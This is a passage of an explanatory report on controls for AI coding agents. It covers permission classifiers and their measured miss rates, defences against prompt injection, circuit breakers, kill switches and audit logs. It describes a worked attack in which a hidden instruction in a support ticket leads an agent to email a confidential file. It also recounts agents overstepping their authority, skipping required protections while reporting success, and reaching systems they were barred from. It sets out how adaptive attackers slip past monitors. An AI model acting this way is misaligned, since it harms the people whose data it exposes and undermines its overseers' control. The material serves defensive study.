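Some companies don't leave such cases to the classifier. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes three of Anthropic's customers. At one, Garner Health, the platform engineering manager set auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages, because he doesn't want an agent to contact people on his behalf. The same setting would have stopped the theft of the customer file, but it would also have stopped every legitimate email from the support assistant. Engineers at another, the self-driving company Nuro, use fixed rules to forbid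 the most dangerous commands and leave the rest to the classifier.

Injection can still affect the classifier when tool results are hidden from it, because it reads the tool calls that a hijacked agent writes. Anthropic accepts that an injection that hijacks the agent may also get past the classifier, and gives this as the reason for scanning tool results first.

The main agent can start subagents to do parts of a task, and these need extra checks. A subagent receives its instructions from the main agent where a user's message would normally be, so any task it receives looks authorised. The classifier therefore checks the task when the main agent hands it over. It also reviews the subagent's actions at the end, in case something the subagent read has hijacked it. If this review finds a problem, the main agent still gets the results, but with a warning.

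### Anthropic's results from March 2026

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions. The first row shows the percentage of harmless actions it blocked, and the other two show the percentage of dangerous actions it allowed.

| Test set | Number of actions | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions | 10,000 | 8.5% blocked | 0.4% blocked |
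| Real overeager actions | 52 | 6.6% allowed | 17% allowed |
| Synthetic attempts at data theft | 1,000 | 1.8% allowed | 5.7% allowed |

The second stage makes auto mode bearable. Without it, the classifier would block about one harmless action in twelve. But this stage only reconsiders actions that the first has flagged, so it can only increase the number of dangerous actions that get through. In the data-theft test, it allowed 39 attempts that the first stage had caught, which raised the number of misses from 18 to 57.

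Anthropic examined the overeager actions that got through and found that the classifier had usually identified the danger but accepted weak evidence of the user's consent. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to the code), the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

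The 17% is an imprecise estimate because it rests on only 52 actions, of which about nine got through. Wilson's formula, a standard way to calculate a 95% confidence interval for a proportion, gives

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 9/52, n = 52 and z = 1.96, the interval for the true rate on actions like these runs from 9.4% to 29.7%. The set is small because Anthropic could only include dangerous actions that Claude had attempted in real sessions and that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards. Dangerous actions that nobody noticed are missing from it, and the classifier may be worse at catching those.

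None of the three figures measures resistance to prompt injection. Anthropic tuned the classifier for overeager behaviour and honest mistakes because it had examples of both from its own testing. An overeager agent and one hijacked by a web page may issue the same command, such as deleting too many branches, and the classifier can block it in either case. But an attacker, unlike an overeager agent, has a reason to disguise a harmful action as part of the task. The data-theft set comes closest to testing an attack, and many of its examples disguise what they do. But it is a fixed set of generated examples, so it doesn't test the classifier against an attacker who learns from failed attempts and tries again.

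### People and auto mode on the same commands

On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Anthropic announced in October that most other Claude apps would follow on those plans, and that it would email enterprise administrators before changing the default for their accounts. The documentation page *Choose a permission mode* now lists auto mode as the built-in default for interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code.

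Anthropic's main evidence for the change was an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in a purpose-built environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. None of the dangerous commands ran, even when a tester approved one.

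Anthropic's counts make it possible to compare the two sets of decisions:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

In this experiment, requiring a tester's approval as well as auto mode's would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, only six more than auto mode stopped alone. The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

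The result is strong evidence of approval fatigue, but the 13.6% may be too low for people doing their own work. The testers were paid, had none of their own code or data at risk, and may reasonably have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real harm. The 89% may also be too high for less obvious dangers, because the experiment used clearly dangerous commands. Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used. If there were only a few, the 1,053 trials are much weaker evidence about the range of dangers auto mode can recognise than about how people behave. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve everything, but points out that it would still have let through 11% of the harmful actions.

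Anthropic found a smaller difference in real use. It had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manual-approval sessions and 2.4% of the auto-mode sessions. But these users chose their own mode, and some choose manual approval because the work is dangerous. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the software company Gusto, told Vorwerck that he switches out of auto mode and checks each call by hand when a session touches production infrastructure (the systems that customers rely on). If many users do the same, manual sessions will contain more opportunities for serious harm, however well people review them. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

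### Tests by outside attackers

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo then tested it again, including on attacks Anthropic had never received. The overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On the unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught, so the improvement seems to extend beyond the examples Apollo shared.

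Anthropic commissioned a separate evaluation of indirect prompt injection from Trajectory Labs. The testers ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. But this is weak evidence that auto mode helps, because attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average even with the permission checks off. If each of the three models faced all 720 attempts, that is about two successes in 2,160. The attacks were also not adaptive, and Trajectory Labs had optimised them against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. Ten runs of one scenario aren't independent, so it is safer to treat the result as zero successful attacks in 72 scenarios, which is compatible with attacks succeeding in up to about 4% of similar scenarios.

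The results for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, are more informative about the value of a second check, because this agent often followed the injected instructions. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time when Codex had full access and 5.83% in its Auto-review mode, a reduction of about two-thirds. OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published these figures, so they may not describe the current product.

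Willison asked for more independent confirmation of the injection results. Later that month, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack that defeated auto mode, though it wasn't a classic prompt injection. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) describes the attack and reports that in a few runs auto mode blocked the agent's own attempt to clean up. Both men recommend running agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a command can reach, so that one wrong decision by a classifier does less damage.

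### An independent test with ambiguous requests

The highest published miss rate for auto mode comes from a test with no attacker. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but its exact limits were not. The agent had to delete old branches or stored files, cancel computing jobs, or restart services. Each simulated system also contained similar items that the agent had no permission to touch, such as somebody else's job with the same ticket number. The requests varied in how specific they were, how many items they might cover and how much damage a mistake could do.

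The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something, and 142 of them went beyond the user's authorisation. Auto mode allowed 115 of those 142, a false-negative rate of 81.0%, partly because the classifier never received edits to files in the project folder.

| Actions | Unauthorised | Unauthorised but allowed | False-negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to the classifier | 91 | 64 | 70.3% |
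| File edits that skipped the classifier | 51 | 51 | 100% |
| All | 142 | 115 | 81.0% |

The file edits add about 11 percentage points to the overall rate. They were so common because the simulation kept its lists of jobs and stored files in ordinary files inside the project folder, and when the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting an item, it edited the list instead. In many companies, such an edit would change a local copy and delete nothing. In others, software reads the project's files and changes real systems to match them, so an edit can be as destructive as a command. Developers can review edits later, as Anthropic argues, but that doesn't help much if the harm happens before anyone looks.

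Even without the edits, the classifier missed 70.3% of the unauthorised actions it received and blocked 31.9% of the authorised ones. Both rates are far worse than Anthropic's, but Ji and colleagues stress that the two sets of figures don't contradict each other. Anthropic's figures come from ordinary work, where most actions are easy to judge, whereas this test of auto mode consists of borderline cases. The 70.3% therefore can't be used to predict how often a typical user will come to harm. The test also covered only one agent model, Sonnet 4.6, in April 2026, before Anthropic gave the classifier more context.

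Auto mode allowed 94.4% of the unauthorised actions when the request named a single item, and 77.6% when it covered a broad range. Both figures include file edits that skipped the classifier. Some of the difference comes from the mix of tasks for each type of request, but Ji and colleagues suggest that the classifier also treats large batches as risky and cannot reliably check whether a particular item belongs to the user. The information it would need, such as a list of jobs and their owners, is in the tool results that Anthropic removes to protect it from injection.

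The same agent safely completed 29.7% of the tasks with no permission checks and 32.8% with auto mode. Most of the gain came from tasks that involved restarting services, where the classifier stopped some unauthorised restarts of production systems.

A command can also do damage even when the user asked for it exactly. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two such commands that auto mode allowed. One ran a deployment tool that also overwrote the project's source code, and the other updated a database but also deleted three tables. Nothing in the request or the command revealed either effect. The paper proposes running the command in a sandbox first and giving the approving model a short report of what changed. In both cases the report gave the model enough evidence to block the command, and the agent then found a safe way to do the task. The median approval took 3.2 seconds, about the same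 as for a model without the report, and the cost per task rose from $0.017 to $0.019.

### Testing what caused the tool call

Auto mode's classifier judges whether the user authorised an action. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead tests whether the user's request or some retrieved text caused the agent to propose the action. If the agent proposes sending an email only because of an instruction in a ticket, the email is suspicious however reasonable it looks.

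He and colleagues define the influence of the retrieved text on a tool call c as

CE(c) = log p(c) − log p₀(c)

Here p(c) is the probability that the agent proposes the call after reading the original text, and p₀(c) is the probability that it does so when the text still provides facts but no longer steers it. If the user's request already justifies the call, the two probabilities will be similar and CE will be near zero. If the agent would propose the call 90% of the time with the original text and 0.9% of the time without its steering, the ratio is 100 and CE is about 4.6 (using natural logarithms).

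Commercial models don't usually reveal these probabilities, so AttriGuard approximates the comparison by running the agent a second time:

1. The agent proposes a tool call in the normal way, and the harness holds it back.
2. Another model rewrites the retrieved text to weaken its pull. It turns structured data into plain sentences and commands into reports, so "You should send the report" becomes "The text states that the report should be sent."
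3. The agent's model receives the same request and the same record of earlier actions, but with the rewritten text, and proposes its next call again.
4. If the second run doesn't use the same tool, AttriGuard blocks the original call. If the tool and its arguments both match, the call goes ahead.
5. If the tool matches but the arguments differ, a separate model decides whether the original call still fits the user's task.

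In the support-ticket attack, this would probably stop the agent at step 4, when it asks for the customer file. The rewritten ticket would contain only a report that someone wants the file sent, and a model asked for a summary would have little reason to open the file.

AttriGuard uses the rewritten text only for the comparison, because rewriting can lose details the agent needs. When He and colleagues made the agent work from the rewritten text alone, it completed 61.76% of harmless tasks, compared with 70.59% under the normal design.

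They tested AttriGuard on AgentDojo, the set of simulated tasks that Shi and colleagues also used for Progent. Four standard attacks succeeded 16.89% of the time on average against an undefended agent based on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 15.48% against one based on Llama 3.3 70B. With AttriGuard, none succeeded against either agent. CaMeL, the data-tracking system, also stopped every attack, but agents that used it completed only 37% to 38% of harmless tasks. Agents that used AttriGuard completed 67.39% on Gemini and 54.35% on Llama.

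Adaptive attacks succeeded more often than standard ones. He and colleagues built an automated attacker that knew how the defence worked, could observe its decisions and had 200 attempts at each of 61 cases. It succeeded in 6.6% of the cases on Gemini and 9.8% on Llama. The Gemini figure represents four cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 16%. The other defences in the comparison still did much worse. MELON, a detector that had stopped every standard attack on the same Gemini cases, failed in 82.0% of them against the adaptive attacker.

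Every successful attack on AttriGuard had an aim that could pass as a useful step in the user's task. The test of causes can do little against such attacks, because the agent might well have taken that step anyway. He and colleagues also exclude requests that hand the decision to untrusted text, such as "Complete the to-do list in this file", and removed 62 of AgentDojo's 944 attack cases for such reasons. So vague requests are difficult for AttriGuard, as they are for fixed rules and auto mode. AttriGuard also offers little protection against an overeager agent that deletes too much on its own initiative, because with no hostile text involved, the second run is likely to propose the same deletion.

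The second run raised the average time per task from 11.5 to 32.4 seconds on Gemini and from 14.2 to 41.2 seconds on Llama, though CaMeL took well over a minute on both. Long tasks also give AttriGuard more chances to block something harmless. Some of the travel tasks need 18 tool calls, and if each legitimate call had a 98% chance of passing, all 18 would pass only about 70% of the time. The share of harmless travel tasks that the Llama agent completed fell by roughly 20%. He et al. suggest asking the user to confirm a flagged call instead of blocking it, which would let the agent complete some of those tasks but bring back the approval requests that people stop reading.

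## Circuit breakers and kill switches that halt a run

An agent normally keeps running after an action check blocks a call, so if it is following an injected instruction, it may try again in another way. A circuit breaker stops the whole run automatically, while a kill switch stops it when a person or monitor triggers it.

### From failing services to hijacked agents

Michael Nygard popularised the circuit breaker among programmers in *Release It!* (2007), a book about keeping large systems running. He was concerned with programs that depend on other programs. If a shop's website calls a payment service that has stopped responding, each customer's request waits for an answer, and the waiting requests can bring the website down too. Nygard's remedy is to put a breaker between the two, with three states named after the electrical kind:

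1. Closed: calls go through, as current flows through a closed circuit. The breaker counts failures, and opens when they reach a threshold.
2. Open: the breaker refuses every call immediately, without contacting the payment service. After a set time, it becomes half-open.
3. Half-open: the breaker lets a call through as a trial. If the call succeeds, the breaker closes. If it fails, the breaker opens again and waits.

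This breaker protects the caller from a broken service. With an agent, the caller is the problem, and the breaker protects everything the agent can reach. That changes most of the design:

| | Nygard's breaker | A breaker for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| What it counts | Failed calls to one service | Blocked tool calls, or unusual amounts of activity |
| What trips it | Too many failures | For example, three blocked actions in a row |
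| What stops | Calls to that service | The whole run, or the agent's use of some tools |
| What restarts it | A timer, then a successful trial call | A person |

The last row is the biggest change. A payment service may well recover while the website waits, but a hijacked agent won't, because the model still reads the hidden text from the ticket. A successful trial call would also prove little, since a hijacked agent makes many harmless calls.

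Blocked actions are the simplest signal to count, but they reveal only attacks that a check has already caught. Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular told the trade publication IT Brew that he would route an agent's calls through a gateway, a server that can inspect them, and look for spikes in the call rate, unusually large data transfers and repeated permission denials. Spikes and large transfers can reveal an attack that no check has blocked, provided the company knows what normal activity looks like. Normal activity is fairly easy to define for an assistant that opens three customer files an hour, but a general-purpose agent's workload changes from one request to the next, so almost any threshold will be too tight or too loose.

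The company also has to decide when to reset the count. If it resets with each run, an attacker can file another ticket and get a fresh set of attempts. Counting blocked actions across all runs that read tickets from the same sender would prevent this.

### A training method with the same name

AI researchers also use "circuit breakers" for a way of training models, which Zou, Phan and colleagues introduced in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024). It alters a model's internal representations, the lists of numbers that the model computes from a text on its way to choosing the next token. Let h be the original model's representation of a text and h′ the retrained model's. Training reduces a weighted sum of two quantities:

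- for harmful text, max(0, cos(h, h′)), which reaches zero once the two representations no longer point in similar directions;
- for harmless text, ‖h − h′‖, which is zero if the representation hasn't changed.

A model trained this way tends to produce nonsense when it starts to write something harmful, and otherwise behaves much as before. It has no counter, no trip condition and nothing to restart. Zou and colleagues reported large reductions in successful attacks, including those meant to make an agent issue harmful tool calls.

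Later tests were much less favourable. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) achieved a 100% success rate against the models with an attack that requires access to their internals. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) found that human testers succeeded more than 70% of the time against this defence and others that had single-digit attack success rates in automated tests.

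The method also suits some dangers better than others because it needs examples of text that is harmful in itself, such as instructions for making a weapon. A tool call that emails a customer file is harmless if the staff member asked for it, so the text of the call alone is of little use for training.

### How many attempts get through before a breaker trips

The auto mode in Anthropic's Claude Code has a runtime circuit breaker. It stops the agent after 3 consecutive denied actions, or 20 in total, and hands control to the user. If the agent is running unattended, the process ends instead. Below those limits, the agent continues after a denial but is instructed not to work around it. An allowed action resets the consecutive count, so the limit of 20 catches agents whose denied actions are spread among harmless ones.

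A short calculation shows how much protection this gives. Suppose a hijacked agent keeps attempting harmful actions, and the check blocks each one with probability *q*. If the attempts are independent, the check blocks the first *k* of them with probability *q*^*k*. The chance that at least one gets through before the breaker has counted *k* denials is therefore

1 − *q*^*k*

In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, so *q* = 0.89 is a reasonable starting point. The table also shows results using the block rates from the two smaller March 2026 test sets.

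| Share of harmful actions blocked | Chance one passes, *k* = 1 | *k* = 3 | *k* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 94.3% (synthetic data theft) | 6% | 16% | 69% |
| 89% (commands shown to testers) | 11% | 30% | 90% |
| 83% (real overeager actions) | 17% | 43% | 98% |

Without a breaker, the agent could keep trying until a harmful action got through. Halting the run after three denials reduces that risk considerably, while halting it after 20 reduces it much less. To keep the risk down to 5%, the check would have to block 98.3% of harmful actions with a limit of three denials, and 99.7% with a limit of 20. These figures assume that the agent is already trying to do harm, which the best current models rarely do in response to an injection.

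The independence assumption is doubtful, and the true chance of success could be higher or lower than it implies. If the agent proposes the same command again, a policy engine will return the same result, and a classifier usually will too. In the extreme case, where the check always blocks 89% of commands and always misses the other 11%, an agent that repeats the same command has an 11% chance of success however many attempts it gets. As long as each attempt has an 11% chance on its own, the chance of success in three attempts can't exceed 33% (three times 11%), even if the attempts aren't independent.

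The chance that one of three attempts gets through can exceed 33% if the attempts improve. Auto mode gives a reason for each denial to help an honest agent, but a hijacked agent receives it too. If the block rate fell from 89% on the first attempt to 80% on the second and 70% on the third, the chance that one got through would be about 50%. The 80% and 70% rates are invented, because Anthropic hasn't published block rates for successive attempts within a run. Those rates would be more useful than the average for choosing a limit.

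A circuit breaker is useful against harm that builds up over many actions, or against an agent that has to try several times before it succeeds. Counting blocked actions doesn't help if the first harmful action gets through and can't be undone, as with the single email in the support-ticket attack. Measuring activity wouldn't help much either, because sending one email with one attachment is normal. A single irreversible action calls for a stricter check on that action, or for removing the tool that performs it.

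### Halting a run before the harm is done

A kill switch usually works from outside the harness, while the agent carries on. It prevents harm only if

*t*(detect) + *t*(decide) + *t*(stop) < *t*(harm)

where *t*(harm) is the time from the first sign of trouble to the damage. Suppose the support assistant makes one tool call every two seconds. The first suspicious call is the request for the customer file, and the email follows two seconds later. Nobody can notice the request, decide that something is wrong and press a button in that time. An action check doesn't have to win this race, because the harness holds the email back until the check has given its answer. The same goes for a breaker inside the harness that counts blocked calls.

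Slower attacks leave more time to halt the run. An agent that copies 10,000 customer files, one per call, needs about five and a half hours. If someone halts it after ten minutes, it will have copied 300 files (3%), which is still a serious breach.

OpenAI has published unusually specific figures for stopping its own models. On 9 November 2026, it announced Control Room, a central service that can stop model jobs on its research infrastructure. Customers' agents run on separate systems, which Control Room doesn't cover. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, describes how it works:

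1. When a researcher starts a job, such as a training experiment or an evaluation, the job registers with Control Room and receives an ID.
2. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends that ID to the inference engine, the software that runs the model.
3. The engine checks with Control Room whether the job may continue.
4. After a stop order, Control Room records the job as terminated, and the engines refuse its requests.

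OpenAI put the switch in the inference engines, which use a small number of standard code paths, because a safeguard in the job code that researchers write and change themselves could easily break. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*, the design follows Anderson's principle that every access should pass through the monitor, and OpenAI continuously searches for engines where Control Room is missing or switched off.

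A job can continue for up to 35 seconds after Control Room receives a stop order. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI as saying it is working to reduce this limit to zero. The delay occurs because the system caches recent authorisations and reuses them to handle the volume of requests. An agent that makes one call every two seconds could make 17 more calls in that time, enough to fetch a file and email it.

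The 35 seconds also exclude the time needed to detect a problem and decide to stop the run, which was far longer in an incident two months earlier. In September, an agent in training reached an outside chatbot it should not have had access to. A monitor, here another model that reviews the agent's actions, raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and OpenAI says this caused confusion about whether anyone should stop it. Someone ended it by hand two and a half hours later.

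| Stage | Time taken | Calls at one every two seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor raises the alert | Up to 15 minutes | 450 |
| Person begins the review | 3 minutes | 90 |
| Someone stops the run | 2.5 hours | 4,500 |
| Control Room's maximum delay, for comparison | 35 seconds | 17 |

The number of calls is only an illustration, since OpenAI hasn't said how fast this agent worked. Most of the delay came after the alert. If the alert had triggered Control Room directly, the run would have ended within about 16 minutes instead of 2 hours and 48 minutes. Having Control Room would have made almost no difference if the same confusion had still followed.

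OpenAI now lets its monitoring system stop a run without waiting for a person, depending on how serious the problem appears. This removes most of the decision time, but a false alarm can end a legitimate job. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI hasn't disclosed how often it has used Control Room or how many stops followed false alerts. The 35-second figure comes from OpenAI and has not been independently validated.

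### What a kill switch cuts off

Control Room cuts a job off from its models, but CIOL points out that the job's other software may keep running. If the agent has already started a program that copies files, that program could presumably finish the copying.

The AI Kill Switch from CrowdStrike, a US security company, is aimed at agents inside a customer's business. It stops the running agent, prevents it from starting again on a chosen machine or group of machines, and removes its access to the company network. An authorised administrator has to trigger it. CrowdStrike advertises the ability to terminate an agent on the endpoint, meaning the laptop or server where it runs, but at launch the switch stops agents only at the gateway. Endpoint stopping is due "soon". Until then, a buyer needs to know which of its agents' actions bypass the gateway. The announcement includes no stopping time or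 test results.

Other products offer finer control. TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents* lists one from Straiker that can suspend an agent, take it offline or revoke its access to particular tools and data, and one from JetStream Security that disables individual agents while others continue. A person has to trigger most of these switches. Trust3 AI's product is also a circuit breaker because it can trip automatically when an agent's security score falls below a set level, though how well this works depends on the score.

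For the support assistant, a kill switch mainly needs to cut off access to the mail system and the customer files. Removing the assistant from the company network may not do that if both are cloud services it reaches with its own credentials. Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert told IT Brew that companies should give each agent workload an identity and use their cloud platform's controls to limit or revoke its access. Sherlock recommends keeping that identity separate from the identity of the person who launched the agent. Otherwise, revoking the assistant's access may also lock that person out of their own account.

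Sherlock also recommends credentials that expire after a set time. They are a crude control, but they work even if nobody notices the attack. With a 15-minute credential, an agent making one call every two seconds can make at most 450 calls before it loses access, unless something renews the credential automatically.

All the other switches need someone or something to choose the right target. In Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, Ariel Parnes, co-founder of the security company Mitiga, criticized CrowdStrike's product on this point, arguing that stopping an agent is easier than knowing which one to stop in time. The September incident at OpenAI supports his point about timing, and finding the right agent could take even longer in a company with hundreds of them. Unclear authority can also cause delay. IT Brew asks whether the vendor or the customer's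 chief information officer gets to press the button when an agent is built into software that a company buys. A company should settle this before it has to stop an agent.

### The costs of halting

Halting a run stops useful work along with the harmful action. According to the Finnish technology publication ETN, the security company Check Point says a halt could leave a software migration, a customer's service request or a report unfinished. An unfinished report is a nuisance, but a half-finished migration can leave a company with two systems that don't work together. Check Point also warns that users will look for ways around a control that interrupts them too readily.

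False alarms are the main reason not to halt at the first denial. In Anthropic's tests, auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. If every denial ended the run and false alarms were independent, a session of 100 such actions would have a 1 − 0.996^100 = 33% chance of ending because of a false alarm. The chance of three false alarms in a row from any given starting point would be 0.004³, or about 6 in 100 million. The real figure must be higher, because a legitimate task that needs one unusual command often needs several. Still, waiting for a third consecutive denial avoids most unnecessary halts.

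It also gives a hijacked agent more chances. Suppose an injection hijacks one session in 1,000, which is a guess, and harm gets through in 11% of hijacked sessions if the breaker halts at the first denial and 30% if it halts at the third, as estimated earlier. In 10,000 sessions of 100 actions each, halting at the first denial instead of the third would prevent about two harmful actions and interrupt about 3,300 legitimate sessions. That wouldn't be worthwhile if the harm were a deleted branch that someone could restore, but perhaps would be if it were the loss of a customer database. A company could also vary the limit by action, so that the breaker trips at once when the agent tries to send customer data outside but allows three denials for most other actions.

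Attackers can also trip a breaker on purpose. Suppose someone files a ticket that makes the support assistant attempt three forbidden actions. The check may block all three and keep the customer file safe, but the breaker will then halt the run. This matters little if only that run stops, but if the breaker shuts down every copy of the assistant, one hostile ticket can close the support desk. Disruption is a realistic aim, since it was the purpose of the largest group of injections that Khodayari and colleagues found on public web pages. When blocked actions across several runs point to the same sender, the company can set that sender's tickets aside and keep the assistant available to everyone else.

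Control Room involves a similar trade-off on a larger scale. It fails closed, so the engines refuse all requests if the service goes down. An attacker who disables it therefore can't free a job from control, but can halt research. OpenAI has accepted such disruption before. In July 2026, its agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI then paused frontier-model inference in its research clusters for runs that could execute code. It says that making these environments more secure has been very costly and has delayed its research.

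### Safe alternatives and safe restarts

Check Point argues that a kill switch should be the last resort. If an attacker has hijacked the agent, something must stop it immediately and automatically, because people can't react fast enough. Far more often, in Check Point's view, the agent is merely too persistent in trying to finish its task, and steering it back is better than stopping it. Under this approach, a control compares each planned action with the original task and, if it blocks one, tries to offer the agent a safe alternative.

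ETN reports that in Check Point's own experiments, offering an alternative prevented attacks about as well as blocking alone, and agents completed their tasks almost as often as they did with no security controls. ETN gives no figures, and the experiments took place in a research environment and didn't test a commercial product. The advice can also be hard to apply, because it's often unclear from a first blocked action whether the agent is hijacked or overeager. Auto mode's rule is a workable compromise, since it encourages the agent to find a safer path after one denial and stops it after three in a row.

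*The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence that blocked agents benefit from help. The researchers gave seven models tasks that included a protective step, such as backing up a file before changing it or scanning a report before uploading it, and then made tools fail on purpose. A tool failure isn't quite the same as a halt, but in both cases the agent can't proceed as planned and may look for another way.

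Agents went ahead without the protection in 41 of 249 runs (16%) when the protective step failed, compared with 9 of 247 (4%) when a random step failed. No injected instruction told them to skip anything. In 39 of these 50 runs, the agent still completed the requested task, so the user would have seen an ordinary success. Telling agents about the problem didn't reliably fix it. In a further experiment, Ma and colleagues counted 68 runs in which agents kept planning unprotected actions after receiving genuine notice that a protection was missing.

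Their own system, ARGUS, records the protections that each sensitive action requires and checks them immediately before the action, whichever route the agent has taken. In 576 runs with this enforcement, no agent acted without a required protection. In the 288 runs without it, there were 97 violations. In half of the protected runs, the agent also received help finding a permitted route. Compared with blocking alone, this help raised the share of tasks that DeepSeek Flash completed safely after a service failure by 22.2 percentage points, although the benefit varied between models. The result fits Check Point's claim and suggests that help works best when the checks are still enforced.

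Restarting after a breaker has tripped is harder than recovering from a failed tool, because the cause may be in the run's history. If a staff member tells the support assistant to continue, the model will read the hostile ticket again. It is safer to start a new run without that ticket and have a person handle the ticket. Little work is lost if the task is a summary. For a long migration, someone first has to find out which steps the agent has completed and whether the attacker's instructions caused any of them.

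Permissions may need renewing too. In one of Ma and colleagues' tests, 112 operations relied on authority that was no longer valid, and a fresh check at execution rejected all of them. For the same reason, an approval that a user gave before a halt shouldn't carry over automatically to the new run. The restarted assistant could also use an altered form of Nygard's half-open state, in which it read tickets and drafted emails as usual but a person approved each email before it went out. Unlike a trial call to a payment service, this wouldn't treat one success as proof that the problem had gone away.

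## Audit trails and when a record can stop an attack

To restart a halted run safely, people need to know what the agent did and which text led it to do so. An audit trail records both. An investigator who reads the support assistant's trail the next morning can only explain the theft, but a program that reads it during the run can halt the run before the email goes out.

The email rule described earlier uses a very small audit trail as a control. Its variable `outside_text_read` records one fact about the run, and the policy engine blocks the email because of that fact. More elaborate systems record everything the agent has read and done, and check the next action against the whole record.

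### What the trail has to contain

To reconstruct the support-ticket attack, an investigator needs five kinds of information besides the time of each event:

- **The source of each text the model read.** Without it, she can see that the assistant emailed a file but not that an outsider's ticket came first.
- **Each proposed call with its arguments.** The tool name "send_email" doesn't tell her which customer to warn.
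- **The identity used.** She needs to know whether the assistant or the staff member opened the file, and whose access to revoke.
- **Each control's decision.** A missing rule and a wrong judgement by a classifier need different repairs.
- **The result.** An email that the assistant proposed may never have left the company.

With these fields, the log records the whole attack in six entries. The run has no effective controls, as in the original example, and makes one tool call every two seconds.

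| Entry | Time | Event | Source or identity | Decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:14:00 | Request: summarise ticket 4821 | Staff member | None needed | Run starts |
| 2 | 09:14:02 | read_ticket(4821) | Assistant's account | Allow | Text from an outside sender |
| 3 | 09:14:04 | open_customer_file(310) | Assistant's account | Allow | Confidential file |
| 4 | 09:14:06 | send_email(outside address, file 310) | Assistant's account | Allow, no rule applies | Pending |
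| 5 | 09:14:07 | Reply to the call in entry 4 | Mail server | None needed | Email sent |
| 6 | 09:14:09 | Summary of the failed export | Assistant's account | None needed | Staff member sees it |

The email has two entries because the harness writes one before it runs the call and another afterwards. If the harness crashes in between, entry 4 still shows the investigator that an email may have gone out. The harness should not run a call it can't record. Otherwise, an attacker who fills the log's disk can have the agent act without any record of it in the log.

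The order of the entries doesn't prove that the ticket caused the theft. The investigator can read the hidden text and draw the obvious conclusion, or run the agent again without that text, much as AttriGuard does. The model's written reasoning may also help, if the provider reveals it, but the tool calls are better evidence of what happened. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has warned that a model's reasoning doesn't always accurately reflect its motives, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

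An audit log can easily record the wrong identity when an agent acts on somebody's behalf. *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You*, a post by the security training company Pistachio, explains that when Copilot reads a file for a user, Microsoft's log should record a Copilot interaction, not a file access by that user. Pistachio considers this correct because the user never opened the file directly. If the log attributed the read to the staff member in the example, she would look like the thief.

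### Making changes to the record detectable

An intruder who wants to hide the theft, or an administrator who wants to hide a mistake, may edit the trail. A hash chain makes such edits detectable. It uses a cryptographic hash function, H, which turns an input of any length into a short fingerprint. With a good function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same fingerprint. Each entry's hash covers the previous hash as well as the entry itself:

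h_i = H(h_{i−1} ‖ e_i)

Here e_i is entry i, ‖ means "joined to", and h_0 is a fixed starting value. To check the log, an auditor recomputes the hashes from the beginning and compares them with the stored ones.

Suppose someone changes entry 3 so that it names file 131 instead of file 310. Writing the altered entry as e_3′, the auditor gets:

```
h_1  = H(h_0 ‖ e_1)        matches
h_2  = H(h_1 ‖ e_2)        matches
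h_3′ = H(h_2 ‖ e_3′)       differs from h_3
h_4′ = H(h_3′ ‖ e_4)       differs from h_4
h_5′ = H(h_4′ ‖ e_5)       differs from h_5
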